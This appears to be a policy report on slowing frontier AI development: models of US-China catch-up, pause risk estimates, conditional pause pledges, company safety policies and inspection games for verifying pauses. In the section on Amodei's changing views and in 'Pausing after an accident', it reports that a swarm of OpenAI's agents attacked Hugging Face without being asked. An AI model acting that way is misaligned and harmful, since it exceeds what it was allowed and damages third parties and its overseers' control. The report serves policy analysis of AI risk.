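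ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies couldn't follow American work. The second estimate draws on research by IFP, a think tank, which estimated that the leading American companies' 16-fold advantage in computing power should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimated that Chinese companies recover half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. These figures also support the idea that Chinese progress would slow if American progress did, but they don't test Gan's 81% directly, because they concern the size of the gap and not the source of China's current speed.

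Gan shows that a leader can slow down without ever being overtaken, provided it still advances at least as fast as the laggard does through its own research. In the simplified example above, that minimum is a fifth of the leader's original speed. In the full model, the leader must spend at least 0.86% of its computing power on making AI more capable, compared with 50% at full speed. If it spends 0.5%, the laggard overtakes it after about 20 months.

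A leader that slows down may stay ahead, but by too little to be safe. If the leader in the simplified example halved its speed, its lead would shrink from six months to about 4.5. If it then stopped, the laggard would catch up in less than seven months, rather than the 12 it would have needed before the slowdown.

The leader can gain time by hindering the laggard. If the leader is six months ahead and the laggard needs 12 months to catch up, a 10% cut in either diffusion or the laggard's own research adds about 0.6 months to the catch-up time. In Gan's full model, halving diffusion, for example through better security at the leader's laboratories, lengthens the catch-up time to 14.9 months. Cutting the speed of the laggard's own research by a quarter, for example by restricting its access to chips, lengthens it to 13.5 months.

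### What a pause by the leader does to the risk

Gan also estimates the risk of catastrophe while the leader goes from AI that can do the work of machine-learning engineers to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this transition takes 18 months. If both countries race, the risk is 80%. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and uses the time for safety research, the risk falls to 29%. If both pause for 12 months, it falls to 27%.

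A short freeze is unattractive to the laggard because joining would reduce the risk by only two percentage points, and the laggard would lose the chance to catch up. It would do better to let the leader pause alone.

The leader has more reason than the laggard to want a joint pause. If it pauses alone, it restarts without the lead that a joint pause would have preserved. It would pull ahead again, because its research is almost eight times as fast as the laggard's at the same level of capability, but until then its rival would have equally good AI. The laggard has a better reason to join if the pause is longer. Pausing together for 24 months cuts the risk to 7%, and the leader couldn't pause for that long alone without being overtaken.

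These estimates assume that the leader's development alone carries a 75% risk. That figure is another judgment by the AI Futures Project, and Gan treats it as the upper end of a range. If the risk were 25%, a two-sided race would carry a 28% risk.

Gan also assumes that the first country to finish ends the danger from both countries' AI development, perhaps by using its AI to defend against the other's. If each country instead remained dangerous until it had finished its own development, the risk would be 99% in a race, 94% with a 12-month pause by the leader, and 79% with a 24-month joint pause. The leader's restraint would then achieve little unless the laggard also became more careful. If the laggard kept its usual safety program but also adopted half of what the leader learned about safety, the risk with the leader's 12-month pause would fall from 94% to 47%.

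Some rules that make the leader safer make the world more dangerous while the laggard races:

| Rule that applies only to the leader | Risk if the first to finish ends the danger | Risk if both must finish |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, with safety research | 29% | 94% |
| 5% of computing power for capability research and 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| 12-month pause, with all computing power serving customers | 71% | 96% |
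| Researchers may use only older AI models | 87% | 97% |
| Ceiling on the monthly risk | 97% | 99% |

With no rival, the risk ceiling would have cut the leader's risk from 75% to 65%, and the rule about older models would have cut it to 68%. Both rules slow the leader most near the end, when its AI is already powerful. That gives the laggard time to build equally powerful AI with less safety research behind it. The laggard's contribution to the total risk rises from 13 percentage points in a race to 47 under the ceiling and 36 under the older-models rule.

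Amodei wants Congress to set speed limits that would prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Such a limit could have the same flaw if it slowed only American companies, and only late in development.

### A laggard that sees defeat coming

Gan's laggard follows a fixed path whatever the leader does. A real one might panic. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models the last stage of a race, when two countries are deciding whether to deploy AGI. If the first system is safe, the country that deployed it takes most of the prize. If it isn't, both countries suffer the same disaster. Their payoffs are:

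**first to deploy = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I**

**other country = SπV − (1 − π)D**

V is the prize, S the share that goes to the other country, π the chance that the system is safe, D the harm a disaster does to each country, and I the cost of deploying.

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it drops out when a country compares going first with coming second. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. However terrible the disaster, it gives neither country a reason to let the other go first.

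In one example, a system is 80% likely to be safe, a disaster does 10 units of harm to each country, deployment costs 1 and there is no sharing. These numbers are the author's own. Going first beats coming second once the prize exceeds 1.25, but it brings an expected gain only once the prize exceeds 3.75. Between those values, in what Tan calls the suicide region, a country deploys even though it expects to lose. With a prize of 2, for instance, going first is worth −1.4 and coming second is worth −2. Doubling the harm to 20 makes the region larger, because it raises the upper limit to 6.25 and leaves the lower one at 1.25.

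A country that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has an extra reason to hurry. In the example, if it thought its own system was 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70%, it would deploy first no matter how small the prize. Tan argues that the heads of leading AI companies already reason this way when they say they must stay ahead of less careful competitors.

The cancellation effect assumes that if one country waits, the other will deploy. If both could wait while safety improved, the size of the disaster would matter again, as it does in the moratorium model of Roussel and colleagues. Tan acknowledges this difference and treats a rival's acceleration as the default. The model therefore describes a race in which coordination has already failed, and is little help in judging whether the countries could have agreed to stop earlier.

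Tan expects inspections to help at first, because a leader that knows its rival is years from deploying can take its time. Near the end of the race, however, the same inspections could show the laggard that it is about to lose, and it might deploy an unsafe system in self-defense. Tan proposes combining inspections with a promise to share the prize, so that the laggard has less to fear from losing.

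Tan makes this argument in words because the two countries in the equations are identical. We can check it by making one country less safe. Suppose the leader's system will be 80% safe and the laggard's 50% safe, with a prize of 12 and the other numbers unchanged.

| | Laggard deploys first | Laggard waits for the leader |
|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 0 | −2 |
| Loser receives 20% of the prize | −1.2 | −0.1 |
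| No sharing, disaster twice as harmful | −5 | −4 |

Without sharing, the laggard deploys, and the chance of disaster rises from 20% to 50%. A 20% share is enough to make it wait, which supports Tan's remedy. In the earlier example, where the countries are identical, closing the suicide region takes a 40% share. But a worse disaster also makes the laggard wait, because the harm no longer cancels out when the laggard's system is more likely to cause it. A laggard may therefore be easier to deter than the cancellation effect suggests, but only if it knows its AI is less safe.

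As with the windfall clause, sharing helps only if the laggard believes that the winner will pay.

### The Baruch Plan and the Washington Naval Treaty

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons in June 1946, when Bernard Baruch presented its plan for controlling them to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities and inspect every country. The United States would destroy its bombs only after the controls were working. Countries that broke the rules could not veto their punishment.

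The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with a ban and the destruction of existing bombs before any controls. Under Baruch's version, it would have had to give up its weapons program while the United States still had bombs and knew how to make more. It refused, and tested its first bomb in August 1949. Spies had given Soviet scientists detailed information about the American design, an extreme case of diffusion.

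The Soviet refusal fits the idea that a laggard rejects a freeze when it expects to catch up, but Stalin might have rejected foreign inspectors on any terms. The leader's caution also mattered, since the United States would not disarm until it was sure that others weren't building bombs.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is an example of a laggard agreeing to stay behind. It limited total battleship tonnage in a ratio of 5 each for Britain and the United States, 3 for Japan, and 1.75 each for France and Italy. Japan had asked for 70% of the American total but settled for 60%. American codebreakers knew it would accept 60% because they had read its negotiators' instructions.

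Japan had good reasons to settle. The United States could afford to build far more ships, so a race would probably have left Japan with an even smaller share. In return, the United States and Britain also agreed not to build new fortifications across much of the western Pacific. American leaders accepted limits although they could have won a building race, partly because Congress did not want to pay for one.

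The treaty didn't limit the number of cruisers, so competition shifted to them. The ratio lasted as long as Japan preferred it to the alternative. By 1934 Japan's leaders wanted equality, and that December they gave notice that they would leave the treaty. The limits ended in 1936.

Both laggards acted as the comparison of shares predicts. Japan accepted a fixed ratio when it expected to do worse in a race, and the Soviet Union refused to stop when it expected to catch up. Two cases can't establish a rule, but if the pattern holds for AI, China is more likely to accept a fixed gap while it is short of chips, and less likely to keep to it as the shortage eases.

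### What companies and governments said in 2026

Amodei wants to slow down without losing the lead. He calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In his view, American companies can safely slow down by themselves only as far as their lead over China allows. He warns that if they slow down more than that, Chinese projects "will pull ahead" (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

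Gan's results suggest that this limit may be too strict. In his warning, Amodei treats Chinese progress as independent of American progress. If much of China's progress depends on following American companies, a six-month lead could allow a considerably longer slowdown.

For the longer term, Amodei proposes an agreement with China to limit how quickly AI can improve itself. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* quotes his claim that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage. He compares the agreement to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

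The simplified version of Gan's model partly supports him. If both countries halved the speed of their research while ideas kept spreading at the same rate, the laggard would still be six months behind, but the gap in capability would halve because each country would make half as much progress in six months. Whether that is a small sacrifice depends on whether a country's advantage comes from being earlier or from having much better AI.

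*AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump defended his refusal to slow down by saying that the United States was ahead of China and had to stay there, because "whoever wins AI wins". This is a confident leader's position, and it makes sense if winning is worth far more than coming second and the danger of racing is modest. Trump's quoted remarks don't address how large he thinks that danger is.

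In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) accepts the aim of staying ahead but argues that the United States can do so while slowing down. He estimates that it has nine times as much AI computing power as China. If American companies gave up some of their research lead, they could still match Chinese research with a fraction of their computing power and use the rest for safety, security and running more AI. Slowing down would also leave time to protect American models from theft, which could suddenly erase the lead. Parrack calls his analysis preliminary, and it depends on export controls continuing to keep chips out of China.

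According to Berkowitz, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all endorsed Amodei's direction within hours. Altman said progress would remain rapid but should be slower than it could be. Berkowitz questioned whether the companies would agree on what "slow" and outside oversight mean, and whether they would follow through.

China's state media reacted to Amodei's proposal with hostility. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the *Global Times*, a newspaper owned by the Communist Party, which called it an attempt to hold back China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The newspaper's criticism isn't an official negotiating position, and Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, though a hotline doesn't require either country to accept being behind.

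The *Global Times* has some reason to be suspicious. The *Indian Express* article "Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development" reports that Amodei wants to combine a slowdown with restrictions on China's access to advanced chips and measures against model theft and unauthorized distillation. Anthropic says openly that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for China to catch up.

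Some Western critics also suspect the leaders of wanting to lock in their position. David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their proposal was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few powerful companies in one country would decide how fast everyone could move, and he opposes exempting them from competition law so that they can. Cohere is a laggard, so he has a commercial reason to object, but he could still be right.

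The leaders' support for restrictions on China doesn't reveal their motives. In Gan's model, halving diffusion lets the leader pause for about 15 months instead of 12 and cuts the risk of catastrophe from 29% to 18%. A leader that cared only about safety would therefore want to limit what the laggard could copy, but so would one that cared only about winning. China could learn more from whether the United States gives up something valuable in return, as it did in 1922 when it agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands.

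## What does a promise to pause if the others pause achieve?

A company that is afraid to stop alone can offer a conditional pause, which is a promise to halt or slow development if named rivals do the same. The company gives up nothing while those rivals refuse, so companies that would never stop alone have been willing to discuss the idea. Critics think it achieves little for the same reason.

### Contracts that bind only when enough people sign

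Bova and colleagues based their windfall clause on an assurance contract, which binds nobody until enough parties have signed. Economists have studied these contracts as a way to fund public goods, such as street lights, which people enjoy whether or not they helped pay for them.

Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, modeled a group whose members each offer money towards a shared good. The group buys the good if the offers cover its cost, and otherwise everyone gets a refund. The group can still fail to buy it if everyone expects the others to offer too little, because then no single offer makes a difference. Bagnoli and Lipman showed that this failure disappears if people avoid offers that could only leave them worse off and allow for small mistakes by others. They assumed that everyone knows what the good is worth to everyone else.

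Alexander Tabarrok's *The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts* (1998) addresses the failure more directly by having a sponsor promise a bonus to everyone who signed if too few people sign. Signers then benefit whether the contract succeeds or fails.

In both models, someone counts the offers and makes people keep their word.

### Five laboratories and one pledge

The author's own example applies this to AI, with five laboratories that can each pause. A laboratory that pauses makes a catastrophe less likely, which is worth 3 to each of the five, including itself, but it loses 7 in business.

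| Number that pause | Payoff to each that pauses | Payoff to each that carries on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −4 | 3 |
| 2 | −1 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 9 |
| 4 | 5 | 12 |
| 5 | 8 | – |

A laboratory that pauses gets 4 less than if it had carried on, whatever the others do. All five therefore carry on and get nothing, although each would get 8 if all paused.

Now suppose the five laboratories can sign a binding pledge that takes effect only if all of them sign. A laboratory that signs gets 8 if the other four do too, and 0 if any of them refuses. It can't lose by signing, but it has no particular reason to sign if it expects another to refuse. With Tabarrok's bonus, a sponsor would promise 1 to each signatory if the pledge failed. Signing would then bring 8 if the other four signed and 1 if any of them refused, while refusing would bring 0 either way. All five would sign, and the sponsor would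 pay nothing. But the sponsor might misjudge one of them. A laboratory that would lose 20 by pausing would refuse, and the sponsor would have to pay the other four their bonuses.

Requiring every signature gives each laboratory a veto. If each of five laboratories had an independent 10% chance of refusing, a pledge that needed all five would take effect 59% of the time, while one that needed at least four would take effect 92% of the time.

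The lower threshold creates a different problem. Once four laboratories have signed, the fifth gets 12 by staying out and 8 by joining. If it stays out, the four that pause get only 5 each, so every laboratory would prefer to be the one that stays out. If they decide independently and each signs with the same probability, that probability is five in six in equilibrium. About one time in five, fewer than four sign and the pledge fails.

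### How many would stay in?

The pledge above was binding, so nobody could leave once it took effect. Scott Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) models treaties that no outside authority can enforce. In one version of the model, no more than three countries would stay in the treaty. More generally, Barrett found that a treaty could keep many members only when full cooperation would gain them little.

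To see why, suppose some of the five laboratories join a pact. The members decide together whether pausing is still worthwhile, and any of them can leave. In a pact of four, each member gets 5. If one leaves, it gets 9, because the other three still gain 2 each by pausing and so continue. If one leaves a pact of three, the remaining two would lose 1 each by pausing, so they would go back to work and the one that left would get 0 instead of 2. The largest stable pact therefore has three members. It produces a total gain of 24 across the five laboratories, compared with 40 if all of them paused.

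Adding laboratories doesn't make the pact larger. With ten, only three would still stay in, although all ten would gain 23 each from a full pause. If each laboratory lost 14 rather than 7 by pausing, all five original laboratories would stay in, but each would have a net gain of only 1.

This also weakens a pledge that lapses when anyone leaves. If all five laboratories were pausing and one left, the other four would do better to make a new pact and keep pausing, which gives them 5 each, than to resume the race, which gives them nothing. A laboratory that foresaw this would leave. The pledge works only if laboratories cannot leave after signing, or if the others can penalize leaving. Barrett and others credit part of the success of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, to its restrictions on trade with countries outside it. In the example, a penalty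 of more than 4 on any outsider would have the same effect.

The example assumes that every pause is worth the same however many others pause, which may be wrong for AI. If one careless developer is enough to cause a disaster, four pauses out of five might be worth almost nothing. Suppose each laboratory gets the benefit of 15 only when all five pause. A laboratory that leaves then gets 0 instead of 8, so all five stay in without enforcement. Anthropic seems to have this case in mind when it argues that the least careful developers would set the pace. Amodei seems to as well in his November 2026 essay. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he thinks self-regulation is not enough because a single company that failed to comply could endanger the public. If they are right, free riding is a smaller problem than Barrett's model suggests, and a single refusal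 is a much bigger problem.

### Promises that depend on other promises

A promise in an assurance contract depends on how many others have signed. In *Program Equilibrium*, Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) let each promise depend on the full content of the other. Each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move. One such program pauses if the other is identical to it and advances otherwise.

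With the payoffs from Gan's pause-or-advance game, two states that both submit this program pause and get 2.5 each. If one state submits anything else, its rival's program advances, and the state that switched gets at most 1.0. Neither state gains by switching, so mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium even though the game is a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

The program is fragile, because one extra space in a rival's program would mean the two were no longer identical. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mihaly Barasz, Paul Christiano and colleagues (2014) designed programs that cooperate when they can prove that the other will, so the two no longer have to match. AI companies face a similar difficulty with written policies. No two define a dangerous capability in quite the same words, so someone has to decide whether a rival is "doing the same".

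*A Commitment Folk Theorem* (Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai and colleagues, 2010) considers two players who may each make a promise of this kind, a commitment that responds to the other's, or make none and play as usual. The paper shows that such commitments can support every feasible outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could guarantee itself against a hostile opponent.

In Gan's game, a state can guarantee itself a payoff of 1.0 by advancing. Mutual restraint gives each state 2.5, but some lopsided deals also give both more than 1.0. For example, the two states could agree to draw lots, with a 22% chance that both pause and a 78% chance that only the leader advances. The leader would expect about 3.05 and the laggard 1.02, barely more than it would get in a race. A race is also still an equilibrium. The theorem therefore shows that a conditional promise could end the race, but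 not that the states would agree on one or that the terms would be fair.

These results depend on strong assumptions about visibility and enforcement. An assurance contract works if everyone can see who has signed and someone enforces the terms. In Tennenholtz's model, each player's promise is a program that the other players can read in full, and the programs then act without further input from their owners. The commitments that Kalai and colleagues describe also fix what a player will do. An AI company's policy is public, at least in outline, but the company can rewrite it.

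### What the companies have promised

The safety policy that Anthropic replaced in February 2026 included a promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. GovAI notes that the new version dropped that promise but did not lower any existing protections.

In the five-laboratory example, the old promise amounted to accepting a loss of 4, so its failure isn't surprising, but it may still have done harm. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. A rival that agrees will also put less trust in a conditional promise.

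Anthropic replaced the old promise with what it calls "competitor-contingent commitments". It will try to follow its industry-wide safety recommendations when it "can be confident that other relevant AI developers are doing the same". Anthropic decides how confident it has to be. GovAI adds that the company promised to match a competitor's protections if they are more effective and cost about the same. That could spread better security from one company to another, but the cost condition rules out most pauses, since companies are reluctant to pause because of the cost.

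In June 2026 Anthropic came closer to making this promise. In the company's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that, given systems for developers to check on each other, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if others at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. This is a prediction about the company's behavior more than a commitment. They acknowledged that a credible pause needs agreed rules on what triggers it, what ends it and who adjudicates, but they proposed none. Their reason for not going first was that one laboratory could pause immediately, but doing so would change which company was in front without creating the wider deliberation that is missing.

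*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) is the employee petition mentioned at the start of this report. It eventually collected 1,386 signatures, including those of Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, but none of the signatories promised to pause.

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the risks of stronger ones. By 2026, he thought spending an extra year or two on safety could greatly reduce the danger. His view had changed because AI was speeding up its own development and because, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked to. He feared that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

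Amodei's plan has three steps, and he committed Anthropic to only the first, which is to let outside evaluators work inside the company. The second step, common limits on the rate of progress, depends on other companies in democratic countries, and the third depends on agreement with authoritarian governments. He did not make the second step a binding offer. He preferred a law, which "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily", in a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*.

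Two days after the essay appeared, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Four consumers then used these remarks as evidence in an antitrust suit, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The remarks show that the companies were talking, but not what any of them had agreed to give up.

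### A pause triggered by a failed test

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett had proposed a more precise arrangement in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, summarizes how it would work:

1. Developers have their most advanced models tested for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. The other developers receive a warning and pause work on similar models.
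4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and find ways to contain it.
5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

Under this scheme an event triggers the pause, so no developer has to wait for another to stop first. A laboratory also has less to lose by admitting a failure. In the five-laboratory example, a laboratory that reports a failed test and pauses alone loses 4, but it gains 8 if its report also stops the other four. A shared pause would therefore weaken the incentive that Anthropic's old policy created to avoid declaring a model dangerous.

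The promise would not make the others obey the warning, since each laboratory that received it would still gain 4 by ignoring it. Alaga and Schuett therefore describe several versions, ranging from voluntary pauses under public pressure, to a contract between developers or with a shared auditor, to a legal requirement. Felstead observes that the features that would make a pause effective are also the most likely to break competition law.

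A laggard might also abuse the scheme. If its weaker model failed a test, the leader would have to stop work on anything similar, even if the leader's safeguards were better. Much would depend on who decided which models were similar.

The proposals compare as follows:

| Proposal | What starts the pause | What rivals must do | Who judges | Cost of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy before February 2026 | Its models outgrow its safeguards | Nothing | Anthropic | Lost trust |
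| Anthropic's policy since then | No fixed pause, only stricter safeguards | Follow the same recommendations | Anthropic | Lost trust |
| Anthropic's June statement | Not specified | Verifiably slow down or pause | Not specified | Not specified |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Nobody promises to pause | – | – | – |
| Amodei's second step | Not specified | Accept common limits | Outside evaluators could check compliance | None without a law |
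| Alaga and Schuett | A model fails a safety test | Pause similar work after a warning | Testers or a shared auditor | Ranges from public criticism to legal penalties |

The most complete proposal is the one that no company has adopted.

### Pausing after an accident

Companies sometimes pause without waiting for their rivals. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (a form of training by trial and error) and work on its next model, Astra, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Because that pause didn't depend on rivals pausing too, it isn't evidence that a conditional pause would work.

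A company that has just had an accident has its own reasons to pause. Suppose that continuing with a faulty system would cost one of the five laboratories 5 in damage and lawsuits. Pausing alone costs it 4, so it pauses whatever the others do, and resumes once it has fixed the fault. A conditional pause has to work for companies that have had no accident and would profit by continuing. It also has to last until the danger has passed for everyone, which may be long after any one company has fixed its own fault.

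Anthropic's most recent delay fits neither description. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage, from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that he said no safety incident had caused the delay. Anthropic wanted better safeguards first and would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. Smaller-scale research continued, which would make up for some of the lost time.

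Anthropic did not make its delay conditional on anyone else delaying. The delay shows that a leading company can afford to slow down somewhat on its own, but not by how much. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*). Investors may have expected the delay to cost little, though a one-day price change is weak evidence and the essay also contained other business news.

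### Fourteen days alone, ninety with a law

The same essay gives a rare measure of how much longer a company will wait when its rivals must wait too. Amodei wants a law that would stop companies from using a much more capable new model to develop its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, except for safety work. An expert agency could extend the wait. Until such a law exists, Anthropic will observe a similar wait of only 14 days on its own. Diario TI notes that Amodei presented the company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

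Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14 days so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. He assumed, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would come between the start of runaway self-improvement and the level of AI he fears. Six waits of 14 days total 84 days, far short of the extra year or two that Amodei had written in September could make a large difference. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, which is at least in the right range.

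Even these totals are probably too high, because a company can keep improving its next model with older AI during the wait. But if Anthropic means what it says, it would accept a wait of 60 to 90 days instead of 14, four to six times as long, in exchange for the same restriction on everyone else. That is a conditional promise with specific numbers, although it is addressed to Congress and not to other companies.

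In Part 2 of his essay, Amodei makes another promise in passing. He says that he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This pause would not depend on any rival, but only the company would judge whether it was time to stop. The promise is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's argument for weakening its policy in February, which applies just as well to a careful company that no longer believes AI can be built safely.

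### What governments and companies agreed that autumn

The autumn's declarations produced no public agreement to pause if others paused. The nearest thing to a new international agreement was the "Paris call for AI safety and security" in November. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists six governments (Canada, France, the Netherlands, Norway, Finland and Bahrain) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere, among the signatories. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong.

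A shutdown after something goes wrong is more like a pause after an accident than a pause conditional on rivals pausing. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed the commitments, and BetaKit found it unclear how anyone would enforce them. In Barrett's terms, several of the parties that mattered most had not joined, and those that had joined had promised little that would be hard to keep.

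On 30 November, the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Laboratories would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. Demis Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reported no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay.

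### Does everyone just wait for everyone else?

If five companies each promise to pause once the other four have paused, all five can keep their promises forever without anyone stopping. History so far gives this objection some support. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every laboratory to stop training its most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no laboratory paused. Felstead thinks this was because none of them could be confident that the others would follow. Amodei's explanation, that a pause would have been of little use at the time, is also possible, so the letter is not a clean test of the objection.

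PYMNTS's *Anthropic Wants a Global AI Pause If Everyone Else Does* makes the same point about Anthropic's June statement, which did not commit the company to acting alone. A company could issue such a statement, get credit for it and carry on as before.

The objection is weaker against some conditional promises than others. The five companies are stuck because each will pause only after the others have paused. An assurance contract avoids this by making each company's pause depend on the others' signatures instead. The companies can sign one at a time because none has to stop work until the last one signs, and then they all stop at once.

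Defenders of conditional promises also reply that such promises reveal who is willing to pause. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed the July petition because it helped establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Common knowledge could matter a great deal in an assurance game like the earlier one, where pausing was worthwhile only if a state was at least two-thirds confident that its rival would pause too.

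How much a signature should raise that confidence depends on who else would have signed. Suppose a company thinks there is an even chance that its rival is sincere, and that a sincere rival would certainly sign. If an insincere rival would sign half the time, a signature raises the chance of sincerity to 67%, which is just enough. If an insincere rival would sign 90% of the time, it rises only to 53%. (These numbers are also the author's own.)

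An insincere company has little reason to refuse to sign a statement that binds nobody. Even signing a binding pledge is weaker evidence of sincerity than it seems while other signatures are missing, because a company that doesn't want to pause can sign early and count on someone else to refuse. The last signature is the strongest evidence, because it triggers the pause for everyone.

To show that it is willing to pause if others do, a company could publish terms that a rival could accept. Anthropic's June statement gives Google DeepMind or OpenAI nothing to accept, because it doesn't say which work would have to stop, for how long, or what evidence would satisfy Anthropic that they had stopped.

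## How much inspection deters cheating when inspectors can miss it?

A company or state that agrees to pause may still train AI in secret. Inspections can discourage this, but they cost money and even careful inspectors miss things. Researchers model this problem with inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources tries to deter a party that would like to break the rules and can plan around the inspections.

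These models come from Cold War arms control. In 1962 the mathematician Melvin Dresher studied how to spread a few inspections over a longer period when the other side can count them. Michael Maschler showed in 1966 that an inspector does better by announcing its plan and sticking to it. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes how researchers have since applied the same ideas to auditing, insurance and environmental monitoring.

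### Why both sides keep each other guessing

Suppose a state that has agreed to pause gains 4 if it cheats undetected and loses 12 if an inspector catches it. The inspector loses 1 each time it inspects and 10 if cheating goes undetected. Detection prevents the loss of 10. For now, assume that an inspection always finds a violation. The state's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Inspect | Don't inspect |
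|---|---|---|
| **State complies** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| **State cheats** | −12, −1 | 4, −10 |

If the inspector always came, the state would comply and the inspections would be a waste of money, but if the inspector then stopped coming, the state would cheat and inspections would be worthwhile again. No pair of fixed choices is therefore an equilibrium. In the only equilibrium, the inspector chooses at random whether to inspect and the state chooses at random whether to cheat, each with odds that leave the other indifferent between its two options.

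If the inspector comes with probability q, cheating brings the state

**4(1 − q) − 12q = 4 − 16q**

on average, compared with 0 for complying. The two are equal when q is 25%. If the state cheats with probability p, an inspection costs 1 and averts an expected loss of 10p, so the inspector is indifferent when p is 10%. In general:

**inspection rate = gain from cheating ÷ (gain + penalty)**

**cheating rate = cost of an inspection ÷ loss averted by detection**

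The 10% makes more sense as the level of suspicion at which an inspection becomes worth its cost, because a government is unlikely to decide at random whether to break a treaty.

### Why heavier penalties may not reduce cheating

Tripling the penalty to 36 cuts the inspection rate from 25% to 10%, but the cheating rate stays at 10%. The heavier penalty at first makes the state more cautious. The inspector then has less reason to inspect, so it inspects less often until cheating is as tempting as before. The cheating rate depends only on the inspector's costs and losses, which the penalty doesn't change.

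The inspector ends up no better off. It spends 0.15 less per period on inspections but loses 0.15 more per period because the share of periods with undetected cheating rises from 7.5% to 9%.

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which applies an inspection game to auditing AI systems, calls this result the "paradox of penalties" and notes that later researchers have debated how robust it is. People don't always follow the theory. In laboratory experiments published in 2009, Heiko Rauhut found that heavier penalties reduced cheating as well as inspections.

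The paradox also disappears if the inspector keeps the fine. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) analyzes such a game, in which the inspector loses as much from undetected cheating as the cheat gains. If that gain is 4 and an inspection costs 1, tripling the fine from 12 to 36 would cut cheating from about 6% to 2.5%, because a larger fine makes inspections more profitable. A state that catches a rival training AI in secret will rarely collect anything comparable to such a fine.

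Cheaper inspections reduce cheating in both versions. In the original example, halving the cost of an inspection halves the cheating rate to 5%. Greater harm from undetected cheating also lowers the rate, because it gives the inspector more reason to inspect. If that harm were a thousand times the cost of an inspection, the cheating rate would be 0.1%.

### Announcing the inspection rate

An inspector does much better if it can publicly commit to an inspection rate. If it promises to inspect slightly more than 25% of the time, and the state believes it, the state complies every time. This reduces the inspector's combined loss from inspections and missed violations from 1 to about 0.25 per period.

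Heavier penalties now become useful. With a penalty of 36, the inspector could promise a rate just above 10% and pay only about 0.1.

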